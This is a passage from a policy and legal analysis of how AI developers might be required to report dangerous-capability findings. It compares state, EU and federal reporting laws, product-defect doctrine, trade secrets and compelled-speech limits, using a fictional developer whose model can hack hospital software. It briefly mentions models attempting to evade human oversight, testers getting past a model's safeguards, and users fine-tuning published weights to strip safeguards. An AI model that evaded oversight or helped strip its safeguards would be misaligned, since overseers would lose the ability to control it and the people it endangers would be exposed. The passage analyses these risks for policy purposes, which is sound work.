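| California, SB 53 | Public summary of risk assessments | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Public transparency report | Within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
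| Illinois, SB 315 | Published safety framework | Similar to California's | Annual compliance audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code | Risk report to the EU's AI Office from developers that signed the code | To the AI Office without undue delay | The regulator can see more than the public does |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in the state bills on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The bills differ more on incident reporting. A company that operates in both New York and California could have to report the same event to New York 12 days earlier than to California, so it may prepare every report to meet the shorter deadline.

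Of the four, the EU's code does the most to get a capability finding to a regulator, because the AI Office can read the developer's own assessment instead of a public summary. But the code applies only to companies that agreed to it, and the report is normally due when the model goes on the market, so a dangerous model that stays in the laboratory could fall outside this requirement too.

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must report serious incidents to national authorities but need not tell the public. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

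The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What companies tell their investors

American securities filings are one of the few places where companies must publicly describe AI risks. In their annual reports, companies must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In theory, this could include the dangers an AI system poses to other people, because those dangers can lead to lawsuits and fines.

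*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested this theory using 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had been involved in at least one of those incidents. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human's.

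For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the company's filings from before and after the event:

| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

These figures probably overstate how informative the filings were, because a general warning that a company's AI might produce false information counts as disclosure even if the company never mentions the incident. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

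Disclosure also varied greatly with the kind of harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk, before or after the event, for 67% of the incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that damaged society at large, such as through disinformation or the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because nobody in particular can sue over such harms, so they rarely cost the company money. They could not observe those costs directly, but they did rule out chance as an explanation. If companies' warnings had matched their incidents at random, about 29% of the social harms would have had an earlier warning, compared with the 1% that did.

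The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but almost all of the social harms were still missing from the filings.

The study covers incidents, so it does not measure how often companies disclose findings of dangerous capabilities. It gives some reason to expect gaps, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack may be strangers with no easy claim against the developer. But cyberattacks and weapons were among the better-disclosed types of risk, so investors may already see them as a danger to the company.

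A more basic limitation is that securities law did not require OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both private, to file the annual risk disclosures that Alphabet and Microsoft must file. The study had to exclude private companies, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

### California's plans to widen the duty

SB 53 relies on developers to manage their own risks and disclose evidence that officials can check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, defends this approach as a response to uncertainty. Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure produces evidence that governments can use to write better rules later.

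They call SB 53 a first step and say that California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state must also decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports to examine first. NHTSA's experience with the ignition switch suggests that the order of review deserves attention, because a regulator can have the right report and still miss its importance.

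The authors know the subject well, but some now have a stake in it. One has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the California report on frontier AI and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. One of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. They propose independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which carries his announcement. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings.

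If an auditor were testing Halden's model in March, the state could learn of the danger before release, or even if Halden never released the model. The finding would also come from someone outside the company, though auditors can face pressure too. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the expert panel suggested the state consider assigning auditors itself.

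The panel would also widen the range of reportable incidents, cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The shorter deadline would matter most after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, when other companies might still be able to protect themselves, but it would not affect findings that don't count as incidents.

State officials would also gain the power to order the immediate shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for an injunction. Officials would have to learn of the danger in time to use this power, so it would depend heavily on the auditors and the reporting rules.

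None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law."

### Proposals in Congress

Federal legislation could overtake state law. Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to tell the department about any "imminent enumerated risk".

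The 72-hour rule could require disclosure of a dangerous capability before anyone is hurt, but much would depend on how "imminent" is interpreted. An evaluator who found that a model could help make a biological weapon might decide that the danger was serious but not imminent, because the model had not been released.

The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Companies would have a single set of rules, but California might lose the chance to adopt stricter ones. Only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model, and only if the foreseeable harm were as large as the catastrophes in SB 53. Anthropic would have to follow these rules, so it has an interest in what they require.

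Other proposals are before Congress. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Merken and Scarcella report that its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists several bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reporting, evaluations before release, and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None had become law when he wrote.

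The November 2026 election improved the chances of binding federal rules on AI, but perhaps not by enough. Rob Wiblin, who favours much stronger regulation, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Democrats would have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. President Trump opposes such rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

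Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win that much support, though he is less sure of this than of support for some other measures, such as stricter chip export controls. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

Congress could obtain some findings without passing a law. Wiblin suggests calling AI company staff to hearings and asking them under oath whether their company has withheld any safety test results because they were embarrassing.

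## Is a dangerous capability a defect?

Under current product law, a dangerous capability would usually not count as a defect by itself. A test result can meet the law's requirements for evidence and severity, because companies sometimes have to report a risk before it has hurt anyone. But the duty to report also depends on a fault, a harmful event or a product already on the market, and a finding about an unreleased AI model may involve none of these.

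### How the existing triggers would apply

Suppose testers at Halden, the fictional developer, find that its new model can discover unknown flaws in hospital software and write programs to exploit them. Halden has not released the model, and nobody has used it to attack a hospital.

| Trigger | What the finding meets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC: substantial product hazard | Severe risk to the public; test evidence | A defect; a consumer product; distribution |
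| CPSC: unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Severe risk; test evidence; no defect needed | A consumer product; distribution |
| NHTSA: a defect that poses an unreasonable risk | Risk to the public, including people who never used the product | A defect; a vehicle |
| FDA: adverse event | No fault or proof of cause needed; abuse counts | A harmful event; a medical product |

Under the CPSC's definition, a safety rule violation or a product defect is a substantial product hazard if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. No CPSC safety rule covers hacking ability, so Halden's model would qualify only if it had a defect. The rest of the test is easier to meet, because even one defective product can be a substantial hazard if the possible injury is serious (CPSC, 2019). Companies should report before that injury occurs, and the evidence they should study includes results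 from independent testing laboratories.

However, the duty covers only products "distributed in commerce", so Halden could keep the finding to itself while the model stayed in the laboratory. The separate duty to report unreasonable risks to the CPSC does not require a defect, but it has the same limit.

The danger to the hospital's patients would fit NHTSA's term "unreasonable risk", but a recall also requires a safety defect. An adverse event under the FDA's rules does not require a defect, but someone must already have been harmed.

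### When the product works as intended

The CPSC can consider a product defective even if it matches its design exactly, when the design creates a risk of injury. One of its examples is a kite made of material that conducts electricity. The material makes the kite beautiful, but the agency considers it a design defect because it can electrocute someone if the kite is long enough to reach a power line from near the ground. A sharp knife is not defective, because it must be sharp to be useful and its usefulness outweighs the danger.

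Halden's model looks more like the knife, since a hospital that wants to repair its software needs the same skill as an attacker. But Halden might be able to control who gets that skill, by offering the full model only to vetted security teams or by training the public version to refuse to write working attacks. If so, releasing the model without such limits would look more like selling the kite, which the manufacturer could have made from a safer material. The defect would be the missing safeguard, and the capability finding would be evidence that the model needed one.

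The other factors on the CPSC's list could also count against Halden. They include how many people the product exposes to the risk, how obvious the risk is, and whether warnings can reduce it. Everyone knows that a knife can cut, and one knife can injure only a few people at a time, but few hospital patients would know that a new AI model had put them at risk. The argument for a defect is stronger still when the model can help with biological weapons, because very few customers have a legitimate use for that help.

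Drug law deals with a similar problem without calling the product defective. An opioid's label warns of abuse and addiction, and other laws restrict who can prescribe and dispense the drug. This is probably a better model than a recall for a capability with both good and bad uses. But it works partly because the FDA approves the drug before sale and a doctor decides who gets it. An AI developer could publish an equally frank description of its model and release it without either control.

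### The cars that were easy to steal

Product law is also uncertain when the harm comes through someone else's crime. From 2011 to 2022, Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without engine immobilizers, which stop a car from starting without the right electronic key. Almost every other new car had one, and so did the same models in Canada and Europe, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025).

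Thieves in Milwaukee began exploiting the weakness in 2021. A TikTok video that July showed how to start the cars with household items, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues; SRS Keeps NHTSA Apprised*. Insurance data cited in *NHTSA’s (Not/Can’t Be) On It* (Kane, Liberman and Black, 2024) show that theft claims for Hyundais and Kias without immobilizers rose from about 1 per 1,000 vehicles in the first half of 2020 to 11.2 in the first half of 2023, while the rate for other cars stayed flat.

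In April 2023, 18 state attorneys general asked NHTSA for a recall that would add immobilizers to the Hyundai and Kia cars. They linked the thefts to at least eight deaths. NHTSA declined, as Top Class Actions (2023) reported on 30 June. *Feds decline to recall vulnerable Hyundai and Kia vehicles*, NBC News Clone's repost of an NBC News report, quotes NHTSA's letter. In it, agency official Cem Hatipoglu wrote that NHTSA had not found a safety defect or a violation of its standards "at this time". He explained that federal rules do not require immobilizers and that the relevant standard "does not contemplate actions taken by criminal actors" who break open the steering column.

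Neither reason fully answers the states' request. A car can meet every federal standard and still have a safety defect, so the lack of a rule on immobilizers does not rule one out. Kane and colleagues point out that NHTSA's theft standard dates from 1968, when the agency wanted to stop casual thieves from taking easy targets and endangering others on the road. Their firm had petitioned NHTSA to change how it tests for compliance, so they are not neutral, but the history weakens the agency's argument. Still, NHTSA's refusal shows that a regulator can treat a foreseeable crime as a matter for the police even when a simple safeguard would have made it much harder to commit.

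An AI developer's position is a little different because the attacker may be its own customer. When the CPSC decides whether a risk makes a product defective, the factors it may consider include "consumer misuse" and whether the company could have foreseen it (Buerkle, 2017, *Opinion of Acting Chairman Buerkle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part*). The rule's example is a power tool sold without adequate instructions, which is a very different case from a customer who sets out to attack a hospital. A regulator could read the rule broadly enough to cover that customer, but the thefts suggest that it might not.

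### What Hyundai and Kia did instead

In February 2023, two months before the states asked for a recall, Hyundai and Kia announced a free software update. The update required the key to be in the ignition for the car to start and lengthened the alarm from 30 seconds to a minute. About 3.8 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias were eligible, according to Fortune (2023). But the update was a service campaign, which lacks a recall's reporting requirements and close NHTSA supervision.

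That supervision could have been useful, because some owners said the update did not work. Kane and colleagues describe a man in Omaha whose daughter's Hyundai was stolen after the update. When he went to see the recovered car, he forgot the keys but started it with a USB cable. A Kia manager said the company's update worked only if drivers locked their cars with the key fob. Hyundai also planned to fit metal ignition shields to 646,000 cars that could not take the software.

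The states eventually got more through a settlement that a coalition of 36 attorneys general announced in December 2025. The companies agreed to put immobilizers in all future cars sold in the United States, to offer free ignition protectors, including to owners previously eligible only for the software, and to pay up to $4.5 million in additional restitution. The settlement still needed court approval when the California Attorney General announced it.

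The states had alleged that the companies violated federal safety standards and California's unfair competition law. NHTSA had found no violation of the federal standards, and the settlement does not show which side was right. But it offered owners something close to a recall remedy two and a half years after NHTSA refused to require one.

### Victims who never used the product

On 2 January 2024 a teenager fleeing the police in a stolen Kia crashed into another vehicle and killed its driver, 34-year-old Julio Cervantes Ramirez. A letter to the Kia's owner could have protected Cervantes Ramirez only if the owner had then had the car effectively repaired. With AI, even that indirect protection can fail, because if Halden warned its users that the model could break into hospitals, honest users would have little to fix.

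The hospitals and the companies that maintain their software are the ones who could use a warning, but they may not be Halden's customers, so a duty to notify users might not reach them. A carmaker can find its vehicles' owners through registration records, but there is no similar list of everyone a model might endanger.

Courts can award damages to people who never used the product. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. But a bystander can sue only after an injury, and may struggle to prove that a particular AI model helped the attacker.

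### What a recall could do

If Halden runs the model on its own computers, it can add a safeguard, restrict access or withdraw the model for everyone at once. This could work better than Waymo's software recalls, because Halden would not need to update thousands of vehicles. The main drawback is that legitimate users would lose a tool they may depend on.

A recall would be far less effective if Halden had published the model's weights. Anyone who had downloaded them could keep running the old version, and Halden might not know who they were. Halden could publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but an attacker would prefer the old one, whereas the owner of a dangerous dehumidifier has good reason to accept a repair. The safer version might not stay safe either, because users can train a published model further to weaken its safeguards. A refund, another standard remedy in product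 law, would not reduce the danger.

A company's duty to report to the CPSC begins once it has distributed the product. With published model weights, a complete recall is impossible by then, so a reporting rule would have to apply before release to give a regulator any chance of preventing harm.

### AI as a product in court

In the leading early case on whether AI is a product, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her teenage son Sewell, who used the company's app of role-playing chatbots, died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied part of the technology. The companies argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech.

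In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando allowed most of the claims to continue. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective.

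Her distinction would matter in a lawsuit over a dangerous capability. Courts generally do not treat ideas or information as products, and earlier courts refused to do so for video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. If Halden's model explained how to attack a hospital, Halden could argue that the complaint was about information rather than a product. The victims would probably do better to argue that Halden had left out an available safeguard. Halden's argument would also be weaker if the model had carried out the attack itself, since breaking into a network is more than conveying an idea.

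The ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. The law professor Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this may give plaintiffs "false hope". More decisions are likely, though. McGregor (2026) reports in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a growing number of product liability suits have been filed against OpenAI. He also notes that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial, with roughly 2,000 other suits awaiting the outcome. But product liability suits require an injury, so they cannot force a company to disclose a test result before someone is harmed.

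### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would settle part of the argument by declaring AI systems to be products. It would let people sue developers in federal court for harm that AI systems cause. The bill defines a system's "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that an unintended capability was not part of the design.

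The bill would also cover systems that are unreasonably dangerous when someone misuses them in a foreseeable way, and the victim would not have to be a customer. This would deal with two of the problems in Halden's case, but the victim would still have to show harm, and the bill would not require Halden to report its finding.

The bill is less clear about published weights. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification that it had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. If an attacker removed the safeguards from Halden's model, Halden might rely on this exception, but the victims could reply that Halden should have expected someone to remove them.

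The bill has made little progress. WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

### A trigger that does not need a defect

Lawmakers can define a new reporting trigger for AI instead of stretching the word "defect" to cover it. Companies must already report unreasonable risks to the CPSC even when there is no defect, and NHTSA's order on crashes involving automated cars doesn't require one either. SB 53 has its own definition of a critical safety incident, though that definition leaves out most test results.

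According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the European Union's AI Act borrows a system of conformity checks from product safety law, but lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose models. The paper finds that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the voluntary code for those models requires extensive measures to prevent it. In the United States, H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, would define hazards, misuse, adverse events and several other terms for AI. According to McGregor, it would start with voluntary measures.

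Avoiding the word "defect" could also make companies more willing to write down what they find. McGregor argues that AI companies are reluctant to document harms because plaintiffs may obtain the records and use them in court. A report that called a capability a defect would look like an admission. The CPSC reduces this problem by letting a company deny in its report that the product is defective, and an AI law could omit the question of defect. Companies would still have some reluctance, because plaintiffs might use the report as evidence anyway.

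A definition based on capability alone would drop the comparison between usefulness and danger that keeps knives from being classed as defective. Halden would have to report its model's skill at finding software flaws even if that skill did far more good than harm. That seems acceptable if the only consequence is a report to a regulator. It would be much harder to justify ordering Halden to withdraw the model without first weighing what hospitals and other users would lose.

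## Which parts of an AI finding may be withheld, and on what grounds?

When a developer finds a dangerous capability, it has a strong reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, and often a reasonable one to withhold details that would help a competitor. It has a much weaker case for hiding that the finding exists or how serious the danger is. But the law on confidential information does not make these distinctions, and the First Amendment may limit what a state can make a developer publish.

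### Three reasons for secrecy

Publishing a safety finding can harm the company commercially by showing competitors something it paid to learn. It can be unfair to the company if the information is wrong or easy to misread. It can also endanger the public by showing people how to hurt others.

Product safety law allows information to be withheld mostly to prevent commercial harm and unfairness to companies. NHTSA keeps some classes of early warning data confidential to protect carmakers from competitors, and Section 6(b) requires accuracy checks to protect companies from unfair statements. The risk that disclosure would endanger the public seldom came up, because knowing why a dehumidifier catches fire is of little use to a criminal. The Hyundai and Kia thefts were an exception, because the video that exposed the weakness also showed people how to steal the cars.

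With AI, all three reasons can apply to the same document. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, writes a report on its model's ability to break into hospital software. The description of how Halden trained the model could help a competitor. A reader might take a result from a simplified test as proof that hospitals are already under attack. A copy of the attack could help a criminal.

These problems need different solutions. Halden can publish an explanation beside a misleading result, so unfairness rarely justifies permanent secrecy. A training method may stop being valuable once competitors have worked it out. The attack remains dangerous until hospitals have repaired their software. If Halden marks the whole report "confidential", nobody can tell which reason applies to which part, or when each reason will expire.

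### When safety data is property

A company can own the safety data it gives a regulator, and the Constitution may require the government to compensate the company if it discloses that data. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its health, safety and environmental studies. The company sued over provisions of the federal pesticide law that let the EPA disclose some of the data to the public and use the studies when considering competitors' applications. A trial court permanently barred the EPA from applying the provisions.

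The Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) overturned that ruling. The justices agreed that safety data can be property if state law treats them as a trade secret. Whether the government had "taken" the property, however, depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. The Supreme Court divided the submissions by date:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
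|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific guarantee of secrecy | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | The law stated how the EPA could use and disclose the data | No |

Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation afterwards. It could not stop the disclosure.

The Court also distinguished between two ways that disclosure can cost a company money. A competitor might use the data to get its own product approved, which destroys the advantage that made the data valuable. Or customers might learn that the product has harmful side effects and stop buying it. The Court wrote in a footnote that the second kind of loss cannot be the taking of a trade secret, because it comes from the product being worth less to customers. By the same reasoning, if Halden's sales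 fell because hospitals learned what its model could do, Halden would have lost money without losing a trade secret. Halden would have a better claim if the government published the model's training methods.

Drug companies have recently tested how far this protection goes. Oregon requires them to explain large price increases to a state agency, which posts the reports online. The agency must leave out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. The drug industry's trade association argued that any use of this exception would be an unconstitutional taking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Oregon, rejected that general challenge in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Carlos Bea dissented on another point but agreed on this one. He thought companies could not reasonably have expected absolute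 secrecy, because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public interest exception.

The case also shows how readily companies claim secrecy. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report, and Oregon had not published any of the information they claimed was secret. Many of the claims may have been sound, but an agency with thousands to review may find it easier to accept them all.

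The association has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026) lists one of its questions as whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can never reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay private. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). AI developers have faced much less regulation than drug companies, so they could argue they had more reason to expect secrecy. That argument should weaken as disclosure laws like SB 53 become familiar, at least for information those laws cover.

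A developer also has to identify its secrets. xAI claimed that a California law, AB 2013, would take its trade secrets by requiring a public summary of its training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found the company's claims too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI argued that differences between datasets matter to competitors, but did not allege that its own data were unique. A developer that wanted to withhold a test result would similarly need to explain what a competitor could do with it.

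### What a FOIA request can reach

A company has an easier task under FOIA because, since *Argus Leader*, it no longer has to prove substantial competitive harm. The case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual grocery stores had received in food stamp payments. A trial court ordered the department to release the figures because it found that any competitive harm would not be "substantial". The department did not appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, intervened and appealed, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020).

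The Supreme Court ruled for the grocers. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, dissented in part. He would have kept a milder requirement that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

If Halden normally keeps its test results private and gives them to a federal agency that has promised confidentiality, the agency can refuse a FOIA request for all of them. It could withhold even a sentence saying that the model is dangerous, which no competitor would benefit from reading. Under Breyer's approach, Halden would have had to show that releasing the sentence could hurt its business, though bad publicity might have been enough. A result that Halden had already published in a system card would be harder to withhold, because it would no longer be private.

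*Monsanto* gives an agency another reason to announce in advance what it may publish. The agency could promise to keep training methods and attack details confidential, but reserve the right to publish the existence and severity of a finding.

### When the government can make a developer speak

A law that makes the developer publish its own findings raises a different problem, because the First Amendment protects companies from some kinds of compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

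- **Strict scrutiny:** The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny:** This usually applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test:** The government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and do not impose an undue burden. Most laws pass.

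The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to add this fact.

For years, courts used *Zauderer* to uphold many kinds of product disclosures. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court gave more weight to the requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial". California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice about state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is a controversial topic, and it ruled against the law.

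Lower courts have since found that scientific disagreement can also make a required warning controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate for this reason. The same objection could apply to a government-written warning about an AI model, since experts disagree about how well current tests measure danger.

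Letting the company choose its own words does not always solve the problem. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and several other kinds of content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were probably not commercial speech, because they revealed a company's opinions on political disputes. California replied that companies only had to describe policies they already had, but the court gave this little weight. It also rejected the argument that the law was merely a transparency measure, because the kind of information companies had to disclose still mattered.

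The same court has been more willing to accept factual disclosures. In *Stolfi*, it upheld Oregon's drug price reports as commercial speech about products on the market. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, it allowed only some of the disclosures required by two California climate laws. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it held that the state probably could not make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or predict how climate change might affect their finances. It considered the financial reports too dependent on predictions and subjective judgments.

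### How a duty to publish test results might fare

The xAI case is the closest so far to a ruling on AI safety disclosures. Judge Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because information about training data can help people choose between models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces part of his order, in which he found no sign in the statute that California was trying to influence what xAI's models say. He applied intermediate scrutiny and left the law in force for now, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

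xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its arguments, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision ten days later, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief in the appeal that supports a relaxed test for laws requiring accurate product information.

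These rulings suggest that a law is more likely to be upheld if it asks for facts about a model on sale. Halden could report which tests it ran and how often the model succeeded, much as a company reports its own emissions. SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve predictions about what people might do with a model. A developer could compare these summaries to the climate risk reports in *Sanchez*. California could reply that whether a model can break into a hospital's computer systems is a technical question, unlike the meaning of hate speech, and that SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds. That distinction seems fair, but *Sanchez* makes the outcome less certain.

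A duty to publish findings about unreleased models would be harder to defend. Courts have treated product disclosures as commercial speech partly because they inform potential buyers. If Halden decided never to release its model, there would be no buyers to inform, and a court might apply strict scrutiny. The state has a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but Halden could argue that a confidential report to officials would serve that interest while interfering less with its speech.

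A duty to report to the government is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from the legal newsletter partoftheappeal, interprets *Stolfi* to mean that such a duty faces strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if it compels a political or ideological statement. Free-speech law may therefore lead states to require reports to officials without prompt disclosure to the public, which is already the main weakness of Section 15(b) reports.

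### What the public needs and what an attacker could use

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by dividing a finding into layers. Halden's report on hospital software might divide like this, with an invented test result:

| Layer | Halden's report | Who most needs it | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Tests found a dangerous hacking ability | The public | Low |
| Severity | The model can break into common hospital systems without expert help | The public, hospitals and regulators | Low to moderate |
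| Test result | It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts | Regulators, researchers and customers | Moderate |
| Method | How testers prompted the model, what tools it had and how they got past its safeguards | Regulators and outside evaluators | High |
| Harmful output | The working attack | The companies that can repair the software | Very high |

Disclosing only the existence and severity of the finding lets the public ask whether Halden should release the model, and lets hospitals start improving their defences. It also tells an attacker that the model might be worth trying, or worth stealing if Halden has not released it. That helps the attacker, but much less than working code would.

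The method is the hardest part to decide whether to withhold. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether 14 successes out of 20 came from a realistic test or an easy one. A developer could also use secrecy to hide poor testing. But the prompts that made the model attack a hospital might work for anyone with access to the model. Halden could publish a general account, including how realistic the test was and how much human help the model received, and give the full method to a regulator or vetted evaluators.

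How much detail to publish also depends on the type of danger. A model's success rate at hacking usually reveals little that would help an attacker. In biology, a detailed score could show which step of making a pathogen the model helps with most, so a developer might publish only a broad statement about severity. Google made a similarly broad statement about cyberattacks when it wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold.

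A government tester can also disclose how severe a risk is without explaining how to exploit it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The evaluation reported how well the model performed without including attacks that readers could copy. Government publication has another advantage in the United States, because an agency that describes its own test results is not compelling the developer to speak.

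### Telling the people who can fix it first

The closest product precedent is the way the FDA handles security flaws in medical devices. Someone who discovers that a hacker could take over an insulin pump normally tells the manufacturer privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Since 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies seeking approval for internet-connected devices to give the FDA a plan for handling flaws found after sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure.

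The public warning can describe the danger specifically while keeping the details of the attack vague. In August 2017, for example, the FDA announced that security flaws in Abbott pacemakers could let someone with commercially available equipment change a pacemaker's settings. It warned that this could drain the battery or pace the heart incorrectly, and told patients and doctors about a software update. Patients could decide what to do without learning how to carry out the attack.

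Halden could use the same process for each flaw its model finds. It would tell the company that makes the hospital software, wait for a repair, and then publish. This also matches the California report's advice to first tell the companies that can fix a vulnerability.

Coordinated disclosure works less well for the capability itself. The delay makes sense when a fix is coming, but repairing one flaw does not stop the model from finding another, and Halden could not privately warn every company whose software might be vulnerable. With biological weapons, there may be nothing to repair, so the dangerous details might have to stay secret indefinitely. Without a fix, Halden has a good reason to keep withholding those details, but waiting does not make it any safer to disclose that the danger exists.

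### What SB 53 lets a developer black out

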